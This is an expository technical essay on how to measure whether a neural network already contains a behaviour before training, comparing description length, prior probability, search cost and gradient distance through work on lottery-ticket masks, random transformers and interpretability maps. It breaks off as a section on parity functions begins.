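# When description length, search cost, prior probability and gradient distance disagree about whether a network already contains a behaviour

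## Four measures of whether a network already contains a behaviour

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a picture or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. Its architecture fixes the sequence of operations, and its weights are the numbers those operations use. A small network for reading handwritten digits may have a few thousand weights, while a large language model has billions. Two networks with the same architecture but different weights can behave completely differently.

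The weights start out as random numbers. One common recipe draws each of them uniformly from a range around zero, with a narrower range for wider layers. A network in this state is an untrained network. Training then changes the weights by gradient descent. A loss function scores how far the network's outputs on example data lie from the desired ones, the gradient is the list of slopes of that score (one slope per weight), and each step moves the weights a little way downhill:

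θ_new = θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the size of the step. Developers first train a language model this way on a very large body of general text (pretraining), and often train it again on a smaller, more selective set of data (fine-tuning). Fine-tuning can change every weight, or it can leave the weights alone and train a small add-on called an adapter. LoRA, a widely used kind of adapter, adds a correction with relatively few free numbers to each table of weights. A prompt, which is text placed before the user's own, changes what the model does without any training.

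These later steps require very few resources compared with pretraining, yet they can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Many researchers therefore conclude that the model must already have contained the behaviour. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, sort the usual evidence into three kinds: a behaviour can be produced with a few examples (a thousand, in one well-known case, to make a pretrained model follow instructions), by training a few parameters, or with a good prompt and no change to the weights. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, ask whether adaptation adds new capabilities or the base model already has them, and they favour the second view.

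A developer about to publish a model's weights needs to know whether a dangerous skill the model does not show is absent or merely hard to bring out. People who try to predict what training will produce ask which behaviours were there at the start. One such argument concerns deceptive agents inside untrained networks. Each case involves a claim of pre-existence, meaning that a network contains a behaviour before some training, prompt or edit brings it out. A behaviour here is either a particular input-output function or a stated level of performance on a task.

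### Why existence alone is too weak a test

In the simplest reading, the claim that a network already contains a behaviour means that there is some way to elicit it. A toy example without networks shows how weak the claim is when read this way.

In one sense, a string of bits contains a file if you can produce the file by deleting bits from the string and keeping the rest in order. For example, 01101001 contains the file 1100, because keeping only its second, third, fourth and sixth bits gives 1100. *Oblivious Deletion Codes* (Con and Li, 2025), a paper on error correction, gives the exact number of n-bit strings that contain a given file of n − t bits. It is the sum, for i from 0 to t, of the number of ways to choose i positions out of n. For a four-bit file and eight random bits, that makes 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 163 strings out of 256, or 64%.

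If the file has 1,000 bits, a string of 2,000 random bits has about a 51% chance of containing it. The chance rises to 98.6% with 2,100 random bits, and with 2,200 the string fails to contain the file only about once in 100,000 times. Each random bit matches the next bit of the file half the time, so each bit of the file takes two random bits on average, and the chance climbs steeply around the point where the string is twice as long as the file. The chance depends only on the two lengths, so a string of 2,200 coin flips almost certainly contains any given 1,000-bit file, whether it is a photograph, a tax return or a computer virus, though nobody would say that the coin flips had stored it.

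The list of choices is missing. A plain keep-or-drop list for 2,000 bits has 2,000 entries of one bit each. A code that uses the fact that exactly 1,000 entries are "keep" shortens the list to about 1,994 bits. For the longer string of 2,100 bits, the same code needs about 2,091 bits. Both lists are roughly twice as long as the file.

A better code can specify the list in 1,000 bits, the length of the file itself, because if you always keep the earliest bit that fits, the file and the string together determine the list. For nearly all files, no code can do much better, so the string "contains" the file but saves almost nothing in describing it. Anyone who has the string and the list can read off the file, so a description of the list is also a description of the file. Shen (2015) points out in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, a survey of the mathematics of description lengths, that there are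 fewer than 2^n strings shorter than n bits. Fewer than one in a thousand of the 1,000-bit files can therefore have a description shorter than 990 bits, whatever random string is available.

A mask on a random network is the same sort of list, since it specifies which weights to keep and which to set to zero. Any useful measure of pre-existence must in some way count the mask against the claim that the network already contained the behaviour.

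### Description length

The most direct way is to charge for the instructions by the bit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues start from a task T, which consists of a set of inputs, a probability distribution over them and a rule for scoring answers. For grade-school arithmetic the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The description length of the task at level d, given the weights θ, is then

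C(T at level d | θ) = the smallest length(P) among programs P that reach an average score of at least d when they can read θ

Without the weights, the same definition gives C(T at level d). The difference between the two,

I(T at level d; θ) = C(T at level d) − C(T at level d | θ),

is the information that the weights hold about the task. Claims of pre-existence need this difference, because a short program given the weights proves nothing if an equally short program does the job without them. Reversing the letters of a word takes a line of code. For the random string and a typical 1,000-bit file, both terms are about 1,000 bits and the difference is close to zero, which is the answer common sense wanted.

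Fine-tuning, adapters and prompts all count as programs under this definition. A fine-tuning run is a short script plus its compressed training data, an adapter is a script plus the adapter's weights, and a prompt is a script plus the compressed text. All three kinds of evidence can therefore be measured on one scale, and some language-model skills measure a few kilobytes or less.

Description length depends on the choice of programming language. A standard theorem guarantees that changing the language shifts every length by at most a constant that does not depend on the task, but this constant can be large enough to dominate the length of a short program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python without counting the length of its libraries, and they concede that someone could cheat by hiding a whole solution in a library. In addition, no algorithm can compute the true minimum length, so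 every measured length is an upper bound based on the shortest program found so far.

The definition also sets no limit on how long the program may run. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the finished program, not the procedure or effort needed to find it. A program of a few lines can search all possible weights until one set passes a test, and it counts as a short description of the behaviour even if it would take too long to run for anyone to see the result.

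### Prior probability

Another approach dispenses with instructions and asks how common the behaviour is. Choose a random distribution μ over weights. The prior probability of a behaviour B is the share of that distribution that shows it:

p(B) = μ({θ : the network with weights θ shows B})

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate this probability for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. The behaviour they consider is predicting text almost exactly as the trained model does, to within 0.01 nats of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. Starting from the trained weights, they pick random directions and use bisection to find how far the weights can move in each direction before the divergence exceeds that threshold. They then convert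 these distances into a volume, weighted by the distribution from which the initial weights were drawn. The estimated probability is about one in 10^360,000,000.

That figure is best treated as a lower bound. The method usually underestimates the volume because a few very long directions account for most of it, and random sampling rarely hits them. The method also counts only weights that can be reached from the trained ones in a straight line without the behaviour changing along the way. It therefore generally leaves out copies of the model that compute the same function with their internal units in a different order.

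Whether random networks tend to compute simple functions depends on the distribution μ, which we are free to choose. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured how complicated the functions computed by random networks of many designs were. With ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, nearly every network computed a simple, slowly varying function, at any depth and any size of weights. With the S-shaped tanh unit, more layers or larger weights made the functions much more complicated. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (2019) reports that under some settings random networks have no bias towards simple functions, beyond a symmetry that the settings impose.

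One can also centre the distribution on a trained model. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, add a small random number to every weight of a pretrained language model and ask how often the score on a task rises by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = Pr[ score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m ], with ε drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation 0.005

Useful weight changes are very rare near the weights of an untrained network. Around large pretrained models they are common enough to find with a few thousand random guesses, and the share of guesses that are useful grows with model size. A skill can therefore be extremely improbable under the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn, yet fairly common near the trained weights. A prior probability is meaningful only when its distribution is specified.

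### Search cost and gradient distance

Neither bits nor probabilities measure work. Search cost does:

S(B | θ; M, V) = the average computation that search method M spends, checks included, until checker V passes a candidate

The checker is the test of whether a candidate shows the behaviour, and it deserves as much attention as the search method. If the behaviour is "outputs one particular 1,000-bit password" and the checker returns only yes or no, the searcher may need up to 2^1,000 attempts. For the same network and password, 1,001 checks are enough if the checker returns the number of correct bits. The searcher tests any string, then flips one bit at a time and keeps the flips that increase the number. In practice, a checker for a skill is often a set of questions with known answers, so the search is different for someone who doesn't have those answers.

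Gradient distance is the cost of one particular kind of search, the kind by which people build most networks:

G(B | θ; A, D) = the least k such that k steps of gradient method A on data D, starting from weights θ, give a network that shows B

Gradient distance can also be measured in examples or computation instead of steps. These units can give different results, because training can average over a million examples in one step or reuse one example for a million steps. Whoever measures the distance also chooses the optimiser, the data, the starting point and which weights can change. If a model picks up a skill in 50 steps, it may already have had the skill, or 50 steps may be enough to teach it to any comparable model. Only a comparison with a control model, a similar one that never had the skill, can distinguish these explanations.

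Gröger and colleagues propose a criterion that is closer to description length, although it sounds like gradient distance. They train a single constant vector per layer, which is added to the network's internal state in the same way for every input. If this brings out a capacity on inputs that the training did not include, they call the capacity "actualised". If the gain appears only on the training items, they call it memorised. The criterion limits what the training may change but not how long it may take. For one model with 1.5 billion weights, the vectors contain about 40,000 numbers, or about 80 kilobytes of instructions at 16 bits per number.

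### How probability, length and blind search are linked

Definitions this different could in principle have nothing to do with each other. Three of them are in fact linked by simple inequalities.

Guess and check draws weights at random until one set passes the checker. If a behaviour has prior probability p, each draw succeeds with probability p, so the search takes 1/p draws on average. For p = 2^−20, that is 1,048,576 draws. The chance that the search has still not succeeded is about 37% after 1/p draws and about 5% after 3/p draws.

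The same search yields a description. Let the random numbers come from a generator that everybody can run, and number the draws. To tell someone how to rebuild the successful network, you need only send the number of the draw (its seed), and a number around 1/p takes about log2(1/p) bits to write. In the example this is 20 bits. Adding a constant c for the code that runs the generator and builds the network,

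C(B) ≤ log2(1/p) + c, roughly.

If the draws are random changes to given weights θ, as in Gan and Isola's experiments, the bound applies to C(B | θ) instead.

*Minimal Random Code Learning* (Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) uses this idea in compression software. It trains a distribution q over good weights, draws exp(KL(q‖μ)) candidates from a shared random source μ, and transmits the index of one that suits q. The index is KL(q‖μ) nats long, where KL(q‖μ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. This generalises the seed argument. If q is μ restricted to the weights that show B, then q = μ/p on that region, so log(q/μ) = log(1/p) throughout it and KL(q‖μ) = log(1/p).

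Each extra bit in the index doubles the number of draws, and Havasi and colleagues call the basic scheme infeasible for a practical network. *Minimal Random Code Learning with Mean-KL Parameterization* (2023) describes the usable version, which divides the weights into blocks and encodes them one at a time, adjusting the remaining blocks after each step.

The remaining inequality runs from length to search. If some description of L bits produces the behaviour, a searcher can simply try every string of up to L bits. There are 2^(L+1) − 1 of them, so an L-bit description turns up after fewer than 2^(L+1) candidates, or 2,097,151 at most for L = 20. Some programs never halt, as Shen stresses in his account of description lengths, so the searcher must cut each candidate off after some time limit τ, and the bound holds only if the wanted program finishes within it:

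cost of blind search ≤ 2^(L+1) × (τ + cost of one check)

This guarantee is useful for a 20-bit program but not in most real cases. One of the shortest programs in the language-model experiments is 4,358 bits long, and it raised the score of a model with 32 billion weights to 72.2% on grade-school arithmetic. Blind search might have to try up to 2^4,359 candidates to find it. The researchers found it in an ordinary series of experiments because they had training examples and a good idea of what a useful prompt looks like.

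### Why the links do not run backwards

A probable behaviour has a short description, but a behaviour with a short description need not be probable. Levin's coding theorem seems to imply otherwise. It states that if a universal computer, one that can run any algorithm, is given random bits as its program, it outputs x with probability 2^−K(x), up to a constant factor, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x. A simple output cannot be rare on such a computer, because the random bits spell out its shortest program with probability 2^−K(x).

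A function with a short program may not occupy a large region of weight space, because a network with random weights is not equivalent to a universal computer running random programs. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, examined patterns from a very simple computing device, economic time series, RNA folding and random polynomial curves. In all four, complicated outputs were rare, as the theorem leads us to expect. But many simple outputs were also rare, and many systems of this kind cannot produce certain patterns at all. They also tested the rule that the simpler of two outputs is the more likely one. For the simple computing device, the rule was right 79% of the time when random inputs generated the pair, but only 63% of the time when the pair was drawn uniformly from the possible outputs.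 Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) makes the same point about networks, that not every simple function is likely.

Pythia 31M may be an example. A chance of one in 10^360,000,000 corresponds to a seed of about 1.2 billion bits. A file listing all 31 million weights at 32 bits each takes about one billion bits. If the estimate is right, the file describes the model's behaviour in fewer bits than the seed would, and the shortest description must be shorter still. The estimated chance could be far too low, in which case this example fails and the general point depends on the other evidence.

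A fast search does not guarantee a short description either. The searcher whose checker gives partial feedback finds a 1,000-bit password in 1,001 checks, but a typical password of that length has no description much shorter than 1,000 bits. The searcher gets those bits from the checker's answers.

### Why gradient distance stands apart

Nothing so far puts a limit on gradient distance in either direction, and two very small examples are enough to show it.

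Suppose a network has one weight w and outputs 1 if w is positive and 0 otherwise, and the behaviour is "outputs 1". If the initial distribution is symmetric around zero, the behaviour has a prior probability of one half, a search cost of two guesses on average, and a description length of one bit. By these three measures it is clearly present, but its gradient distance from w = −1 is infinite. A small change in w there does not change the output, so the slope is zero and gradient descent leaves the weight at −1.

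In the opposite case, a network has 1,000 weights, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the behaviour requires every weight to lie within 0.001 of its target value (with the targets not too near the ends of the range). Each weight has a 1/1,000 chance of being close enough, so p = 10^−3,000, and the seed would take almost 10,000 bits. If the loss is half the sum of squared distances from the targets, its gradient is the vector from the targets to the current weights. A single gradient step of size η = 1 therefore moves every weight to its target, so the gradient distance is one.

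Training can also produce improbable behaviours in real networks. Teney and colleagues note that complicated functions need precisely adjusted weights, which gradient descent can find even though random sampling is unlikely to. For example, ordinary gradient training produced Pythia 31M, whose prior probability is extremely small, though its exact value is uncertain.

Gradient descent can succeed despite the odds because the loss is a very informative checker. At each step it gives a slope for every weight, and those slopes depend on the training data, which may contain any amount of information about the behaviour. Even so, if training on a set of examples brings out the behaviour, the training script and the examples together are a program that produces it. A behaviour that needs few examples therefore has a short description given the starting weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues get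 many of their upper bounds this way. The bound holds for distance counted in examples but not in steps, because a single step can draw on a data set of any size.

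## Untrained networks that perform a task after deleting weights or recoding inputs

An untrained network that sorts pictures into ten classes is right about one time in ten. But researchers have got good answers out of untrained networks without training the random weights inside them. Some use a mask to delete part of the network. Others keep every layer as it is and train only the tables that turn inputs into vectors and vectors into answers. Either result might suggest that the random network already had the capability.

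### Masks taken from a trained copy

Work on masks grew out of pruning, the practice of deleting a trained network's least useful weights to make it smaller. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found that you can train a network, delete the weights that end up small, return the others to their random starting values, and train this smaller network to about the same accuracy. Their lottery ticket hypothesis is that a random network contains small subnetworks that train well on their own. They did not claim that those subnetworks work before training.

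Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, tested a pruned network without retraining it. They trained a network, identified the weights that ended up large and kept their original sign, then reset those weights to their untrained values and deleted the rest. The resulting network classified handwritten digits from MNIST with 80% accuracy and small photographs from CIFAR-10 with 24%. When they also replaced each remaining weight with a constant of the same sign, accuracy rose to 86% and 41%. Keeping a random set of weights instead gave about 10% accuracy on MNIST, which is chance.

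These masks came from a trained copy of the network, so they could carry information about digits and photographs. Zhou and colleagues describe masking as a form of training. In their pruning experiments, networks did better with the deleted weights held at zero than with the same weights held at their random starting values. This seems to be because most of the deleted weights had been moving towards zero during training, so the mask moved them further in the same direction.

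Masks trained directly, without using a trained copy of the network, reached 95.3% accuracy on the digits and 65.4% on the photographs. With signed constants and some rescaling of the weights, the best masks reached 98.0% and 76.5%. The same networks with ordinary trained weights scored 97.7% and 78.3%.

### The edge-popup algorithm

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, found a better way to train a mask, which they call edge-popup. It works as follows:

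1. Draw the weights at random and freeze them.
2. Give every weight a score, which starts out random.
3. In each layer, keep the weights whose scores are in the top k% and treat the rest as zero. Run a batch of labelled images through what remains and compute the loss.
4. Adjust the scores of all the weights, including those currently switched off.
5. Repeat with the next batch. At the end, the weights with the top scores form the mask.

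Step 4 needs a trick. Whether a weight is in the top k% is a yes-or-no matter, so a tiny change in its score usually changes nothing and the slope is zero. The algorithm therefore computes the slope as if the score itself multiplied the weight. For the weight w_uv on the connection from unit u to unit v, the update is

s_uv ← s_uv − α · (∂L/∂I_v) · w_uv · Z_u

Here s_uv is the score, α the step size, Z_u the output of unit u and I_v the total input to unit v. The product w_uv · Z_u is what the connection contributes to v, or would contribute if switched on. If that contribution pushes v's input in a direction that lowers the loss, the score goes up. A deleted connection that would repeatedly lower the loss eventually "pops up" into the network.

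The largest test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Ramanujan and colleagues took a random Wide ResNet-50, an image network with 69 million weights, and found a mask that kept 30% of them, or 20.6 million. The masked network scored 73.3%, the same as a ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights trained in the ordinary way. The match required random weights that all have the same size within a layer and differ only in sign. With weights drawn from a normal distribution, the masked network scored 67.95%. Training all 69 million weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%.

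### Why a good mask almost always exists

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) showed that, for any target network of ReLU units whose weights are not too large, such a mask exists with high probability if the random network is twice as deep as the target and wide enough. The masked network's output stays within a chosen error ε of the target's on every input. The width needed grows as a polynomial in the size of the target and in 1/ε.

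The proof builds the subnetwork one connection at a time. Suppose the target multiplies an input x by a weight w. The random network imitates this with a detour through an intermediate unit, which multiplies x by one random number on the way in and by another on the way out. Since a ReLU unit passes only positive numbers, the detour needs two such units, one for positive and one for negative values:

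w·x = ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x)

The mask keeps two intermediate units whose random weights multiply to nearly the right values, and cuts every other connection into them. With d inputs, the probability that a random unit fits is proportional to ε/d, so a layer with many more than d/ε intermediate units almost certainly contains units that fit. Each layer of the target takes up two layers of the random network, so the random network must be twice as deep.

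This recipe requires knowing the target's weights in advance. Malach and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can always find the best mask from data alone. A proof that a mask exists therefore puts no useful limit on search cost.

They compare this with a coarser mask that deletes whole units rather than single connections. In a network with one hidden layer, deleting units can achieve no more than training the output weights alone, and it cannot efficiently imitate even a single ReLU unit. The mask over connections is more powerful but also much longer, because it has one entry per connection rather than one per unit.

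Matching each target weight with a single random product is wasteful. Later proofs use sums of several random paths, so the number of paths per weight grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. This works because even a few numbers have many subsets. One random number between −1 and 1 lands within 0.001 of a given target about once in 1,000 tries, but twenty such numbers have 1,048,576 subsets, and at least one subset almost always adds up to within 0.001 of the target. The keep-or-drop list for the twenty numbers is 20 bits long, about twice the length of the target written to the same precision, as with the random string and the file.

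When a network is made to perform a task by deleting weights, the information about the task can come entirely from the choice of which weights to delete. Suppose that every pair of units is joined by parallel connections with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, plus a negative copy of each. If you keep the 4 and the 1 and delete the rest, the total weight is 5. Deleting connections can therefore turn this network into any other with the same number of units, up to the precision that the parallel connections allow. The mask, which records which connections to keep, encodes the weights of the resulting network in binary. The original network is the same for every task, so it would be odd to say that it had anything useful in it beforehand.

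### Counting the bits in a mask

A mask that keeps 30% of 69 million weights takes about 0.88 bits per weight to specify, or 61 million bits (7.6 megabytes). The trained ResNet-34 that it matches has 21.8 million weights, which take up 698 million bits at the usual 32 bits each, so the mask is about eleven times shorter. Using 32 bits favours the mask, because engineers often store trained weights at 8 or even 4 bits with little loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, the trained network takes up 87 million bits. The mask's length is equivalent to 2.8 bits per ResNet-34 weight.

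None of this saving is to the credit of the particular random weights. A computer generates them from a seed of perhaps 32 or 64 bits, and as Zhou and colleagues point out, the mask and the seed are enough to rebuild the whole network. Someone who doesn't have the untrained network therefore needs only slightly longer instructions than someone who does:

I(T at level d; θ) ≤ length of the seed + c

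where c covers the code that turns the seed into weights. The bound holds for every task and for every network that a program generates from a seed. By this measure an untrained Wide ResNet-50 contains next to nothing about ImageNet, however well it performs under the right mask.

Two further results from Ramanujan and colleagues fit this account. On CIFAR-10, masks worked best when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, where the number of possible masks is greatest. Accuracy also rose when they widened the network but kept the same number of weights after masking, so that there were more weights to choose from.

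The other measures disagree about how near the ImageNet classifier is. At least one mask works, so a randomly drawn mask of this kind succeeds with a probability of at least 2^−61,000,000. The true probability may be much higher, because many masks may work, but nobody has measured it. If it is anywhere near that bound, drawing masks at random and checking them is hopeless. Edge-popup found its mask in 100 passes through the labelled images, and Ramanujan and colleagues also used 100 passes for ordinary training, so the gradient distance is about the same whether one trains scores or weights.

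### Selecting a circuit or changing it

On a strict view, a random network contains a dog detector only if some unit in the intact network already responds to dogs. Training would then only have to find that unit and use its output. The units of a masked subnetwork don't meet this standard. In the intact network, other connections also feed into those units and obscure the response to dogs, so deleting those connections changes what the units compute.

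The line between selecting a circuit and changing one is hard to draw. If no single unit responds to dogs but some weighted sum of units does, gradient descent can easily find that sum by training the output layer, and many people would still call this selection. A broader definition could count every function that a linear approximation around the starting weights can reach. It isn't obvious where to stop broadening the definition before it also includes every function that a mask can produce.

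Measured by description length, this is a matter of degree. Pointing to one unit among a million takes 20 bits. A weighted sum of 2,048 units, at 16 bits per weight, takes 32,768 bits, and the ImageNet mask takes 61 million. The more bits the instructions need, the less sense it makes to say that they only point to something already in the network.

Whether ordinary training selects subnetworks at all is an empirical matter, and Pinson (2026), in *It’s not a Lottery, it’s a Race*, studied it in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two output classes. Each hidden unit has a list of incoming weights, which points in some direction in the space of inputs. Early in training these directions rotate towards a few that are useful for the task. Let δ be the angle that a unit still has to turn, and let a be its strength, the length of its incoming weight vector times the length of its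 outgoing one. Before the loss begins to fall, the strength grows roughly as

a(t) ∝ exp(λ · g · cos(δ) · t)

where λ is the learning rate, t the training time and g the size of the training signal. A small advantage in direction soon becomes a large one in strength. By the time λ·g·t reaches 10, a unit with cos(δ) = 0.9 has grown about 55 times as much as one with cos(δ) = 0.5. The strong units then solve the task, the error shrinks, and the training signal for the remaining units shrinks with it. Those units stay weak, and pruning can remove them.

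Pinson trained a network of 250 hidden units on 200 greyscale photographs. A unit's initial direction largely predicted how strong it would become, and its direction after 500 steps predicted this much better. Neither prediction was exact, partly because some groups of units learn later than others and partly because the useful directions shift once the loss starts to fall. The units differed less with 2,000 photographs and a more usual scale of starting weights.

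In these small networks, gradient descent does favour some units because of their initial weights. These units do not perform the task at the start, but they point roughly the right way, and training turns them further and makes them grow. This gives them a shorter gradient distance, which is a much weaker kind of pre-existence than a working circuit already present before training.

### Training only the encoding

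A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, uses an input table to assign a vector to each token (a word, part of a word or symbol). It adds a vector for the token's position, passes the results through a stack of layers, and uses an output table to turn the last vector into a score for each possible next token. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the layers at their random starting values and trained only the input and output tables.

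The experiments used two-layer transformers on four tasks. In modular addition, the network must compute a + b modulo 199, so 198 + 3 gives 2. In the recall task, the input is a list of up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, and the network must give the value for a specified marker. The other two tasks are adding two ten-digit numbers and deciding whether a string of up to 60 brackets is balanced. The width in the table below is the number of entries in each vector.

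| Task | Layers frozen, width 1,024 | Layers frozen, width 16 | Everything trained, width 16 | Only output table trained, width 1,024 | Only input tables trained, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Recall | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% | 27.3% | 100% |
| Bracket matching | 100% | 87.3% | 100% | 92.3% | 100% |

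Zhong and Andreas conclude that the wide random transformer can already do these tasks, and that training only finds a suitable encoding. But an encoding can itself contain a lot of information. When only the output table was trained, the network got 47.9% of its training sums right and 0.4% of new ones, slightly worse than guessing among 199 answers. The frozen layers therefore do not add numbers that arrive in a random encoding.

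To measure how much the trained tables can store, they ran a control with no pattern to exploit. They assigned a random value from 1 to 512 to each of the 262,144 pairs of numbers in that range, so each correct answer carries 9 bits. A transformer of width 128 memorised 80.5% of the pairs when they trained all of it, or 2.88 bits per trained parameter. With its layers frozen, it memorised 4.5%, or 0.41 bits per trained parameter.

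Storing every answer to modular addition would take about 302,000 bits, since there are 199 × 199 = 39,601 sums and each answer takes about 7.64 bits. At width 1,024, tables for 199 tokens and five positions have 412,672 entries, which could store about 169,000 bits at this rate of 0.41 bits each. (Zhong and Andreas list 203,776 entries, which would leave room for only 97 tokens and about 84,000 bits.) On either count, the trained tables look too small to hold all the answers.

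This estimate is less reliable than it looks, because the control used width 128 and the rate appears to be higher at width 1,024. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the input tables at width 1,024, the network got 68.3% of the training sums right but almost none of the new ones, so it must have been memorising. It had stored about 196,000 bits in about 209,000 parameters, or 0.94 bits per parameter. At that rate, the input and output tables together could hold the whole addition table. The addition table also needs to list each pair only once, because a + b equals b + a, and that takes about 152,000 bits.

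The answers to new sums are better evidence. Zhong and Andreas held back 5% of the pairs, about 1,980 sums, from training, and the typical run got all of them right. A network that had memorised b + a could answer a + b, but for about 100 of the test sums the reversed sum should also have been held back, so the network must be following a rule.

The rule seems to depend on both the trained and the random part. Training arranges the 199 numbers in the input table on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so that adding two numbers amounts to adding two angles, and sums wrap around at 199 automatically. But the vector for a is the same whatever b is, so the tables alone cannot combine the two numbers, and the random layers have to do this. These layers need to mix the two vectors in enough different ways for the output table to pick out a useful combination, but they don't need to be specially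 suited to addition. This would explain why width matters so much.

Zhong and Andreas got perfect scores consistently across ten different draws of the random weights, so the particular numbers hardly matter. Whatever is present before training comes from the architecture and the distribution of its starting weights. The architecture matters, since an LSTM, an older kind of sequence model, reached only 53% on decimal addition even with all its weights trained.

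A new encoding cannot bring out every behaviour from an untrained network. Zhong and Andreas built small random transformers as targets and trained the embedding tables of a larger, otherwise frozen transformer to imitate them. The error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32. On simple children's stories, a frozen transformer of width 512 with about 10 million trainable parameters predicted text about as well as a fully trained one of width 32 with 0.7 million.

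Modular addition ranks very high by description length because one short line of code computes it. The random weights don't shorten that description, since using them also requires the trained tables, which have hundreds of thousands of entries. The control's random table ranks far lower, at about 2.4 million bits with or without the network. Gradient distance ranks the two in the same order. About 50,000 steps were enough for modular addition, and 10,000 for each of the other three tasks, whereas 21,000 passes through the random table left more than 95% of it unlearned.

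Prior probability is harder to judge. If all functions were equally likely, a random network would get the entire addition table right with probability 2^−302,000. Some architectures strongly favour simple functions, so the actual probability could be much higher, but nobody has estimated it, and the compute needed for guess and check is therefore also unknown. Each step of gradient descent takes nearly as much compute as a step of ordinary training, because the gradients for the input table have to pass back through all the frozen layers.

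### The same problem in interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a network runs, and some of their methods, such as causal abstraction, also rely on a trained component to reach a conclusion. For example, suppose a sentence mentions two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the next word should be the receiver's name. A candidate algorithm first determines whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the answer. To test it, a researcher runs the network on two such sentences and copies the part of the internal state that supposedly records the order from one run into the other. If the network uses this algorithm, its answer should change as the algorithm predicts. The score is the share of swaps for which the network's answer matches the prediction.

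The order need not be represented in particular units. The researcher therefore passes the internal state through a reversible map, swaps some of the resulting coordinates and maps the state back. Gradient descent trains the map so that as many swaps as possible give the correct result.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, because any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task. The proof requires a few conditions, mainly that the network's internal states never lose information about the input and that every possible output can be reached from every layer. The result seems to hold because, if the state still identifies the input, a flexible enough map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input and produce a state that leads to the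 predicted answer.

Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible map could score well even on networks that couldn't do the task. On the sentences with two names, it gave near-perfect scores for randomly initialised Pythia language models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million weights. The largest began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. In a small random network for comparing pairs of vectors, the most flexible map scored over 80%. One candidate algorithm for the comparison task stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which they attribute to the map still being too small. Like a mask, a map that exists in theory can evidently be hard to find in practice.

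The usual reply is to restrict the map, most often to a rotation or some other linear function, which restores a difference between trained and untrained networks. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained 410-million-weight model, while the version with random weights needed a non-linear map with several layers. Earlier research on probes, which are small models trained to read a variable off a network's internal state, had the same problem. Some researchers tested how much a probe could memorise by itself, and others included the length of the probe's description when scoring it.

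Counting the map this way ranks the trained model above the random one by description length. Search cost and gradient distance are less informative here because the map's training data already contain the algorithm's answers. Nobody has measured the prior probability, which here is how often a random network passes the test with a randomly chosen map.

Even a short, linear map can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment in which a language model is given an extra unit that registers whether a sentence's subject is male or female. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. The model also has a direction in its internal state that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the unit and this direction into one coordinate. Swapping that coordinate then makes the subject's gender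 control the verb's number, although the model itself never connects them.

They found such false features in real models with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Unlike a rotation, their map can read along one direction and write along another. In Pythia 1B, the map made gender control the number of the verb. In Llama 3.1 8B, it appeared to locate the "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition, which rotations had failed to find. The swap needs only those two directions. Each has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits per number the description takes about 16 kilobytes, which is short for a model with 8 billion weights.

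Erasing the two-dimensional space in which the map had found the carry barely changed Llama's accuracy at addition, which fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Erasing random two-dimensional spaces left it at about 99.1%. This suggests that the space plays no role in addition but does not quite prove it, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. A plot of the effect of moving the state within that space supports the same interpretation, because the direction that separates carry from no-carry problems is at right angles to the direction that changes the answer. For subject-verb agreement in number, a feature that Pythia 1B does use, the two directions lined up.

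## Parity functions are short to describe and hard for gradient descent to learn

Edge-popup found a 61-million-bit mask in 100 passes through the data. By contrast, some parity functions take only a few bits to describe, yet gradient descent finds them very slowly or not at all.

A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset S of its input are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the input has eight bits and S consists of the second, third and seventh. In the input 01101001, those three bits are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 0. Flipping any one of the three changes the output to 1, while flipping any of the other five has no effect.

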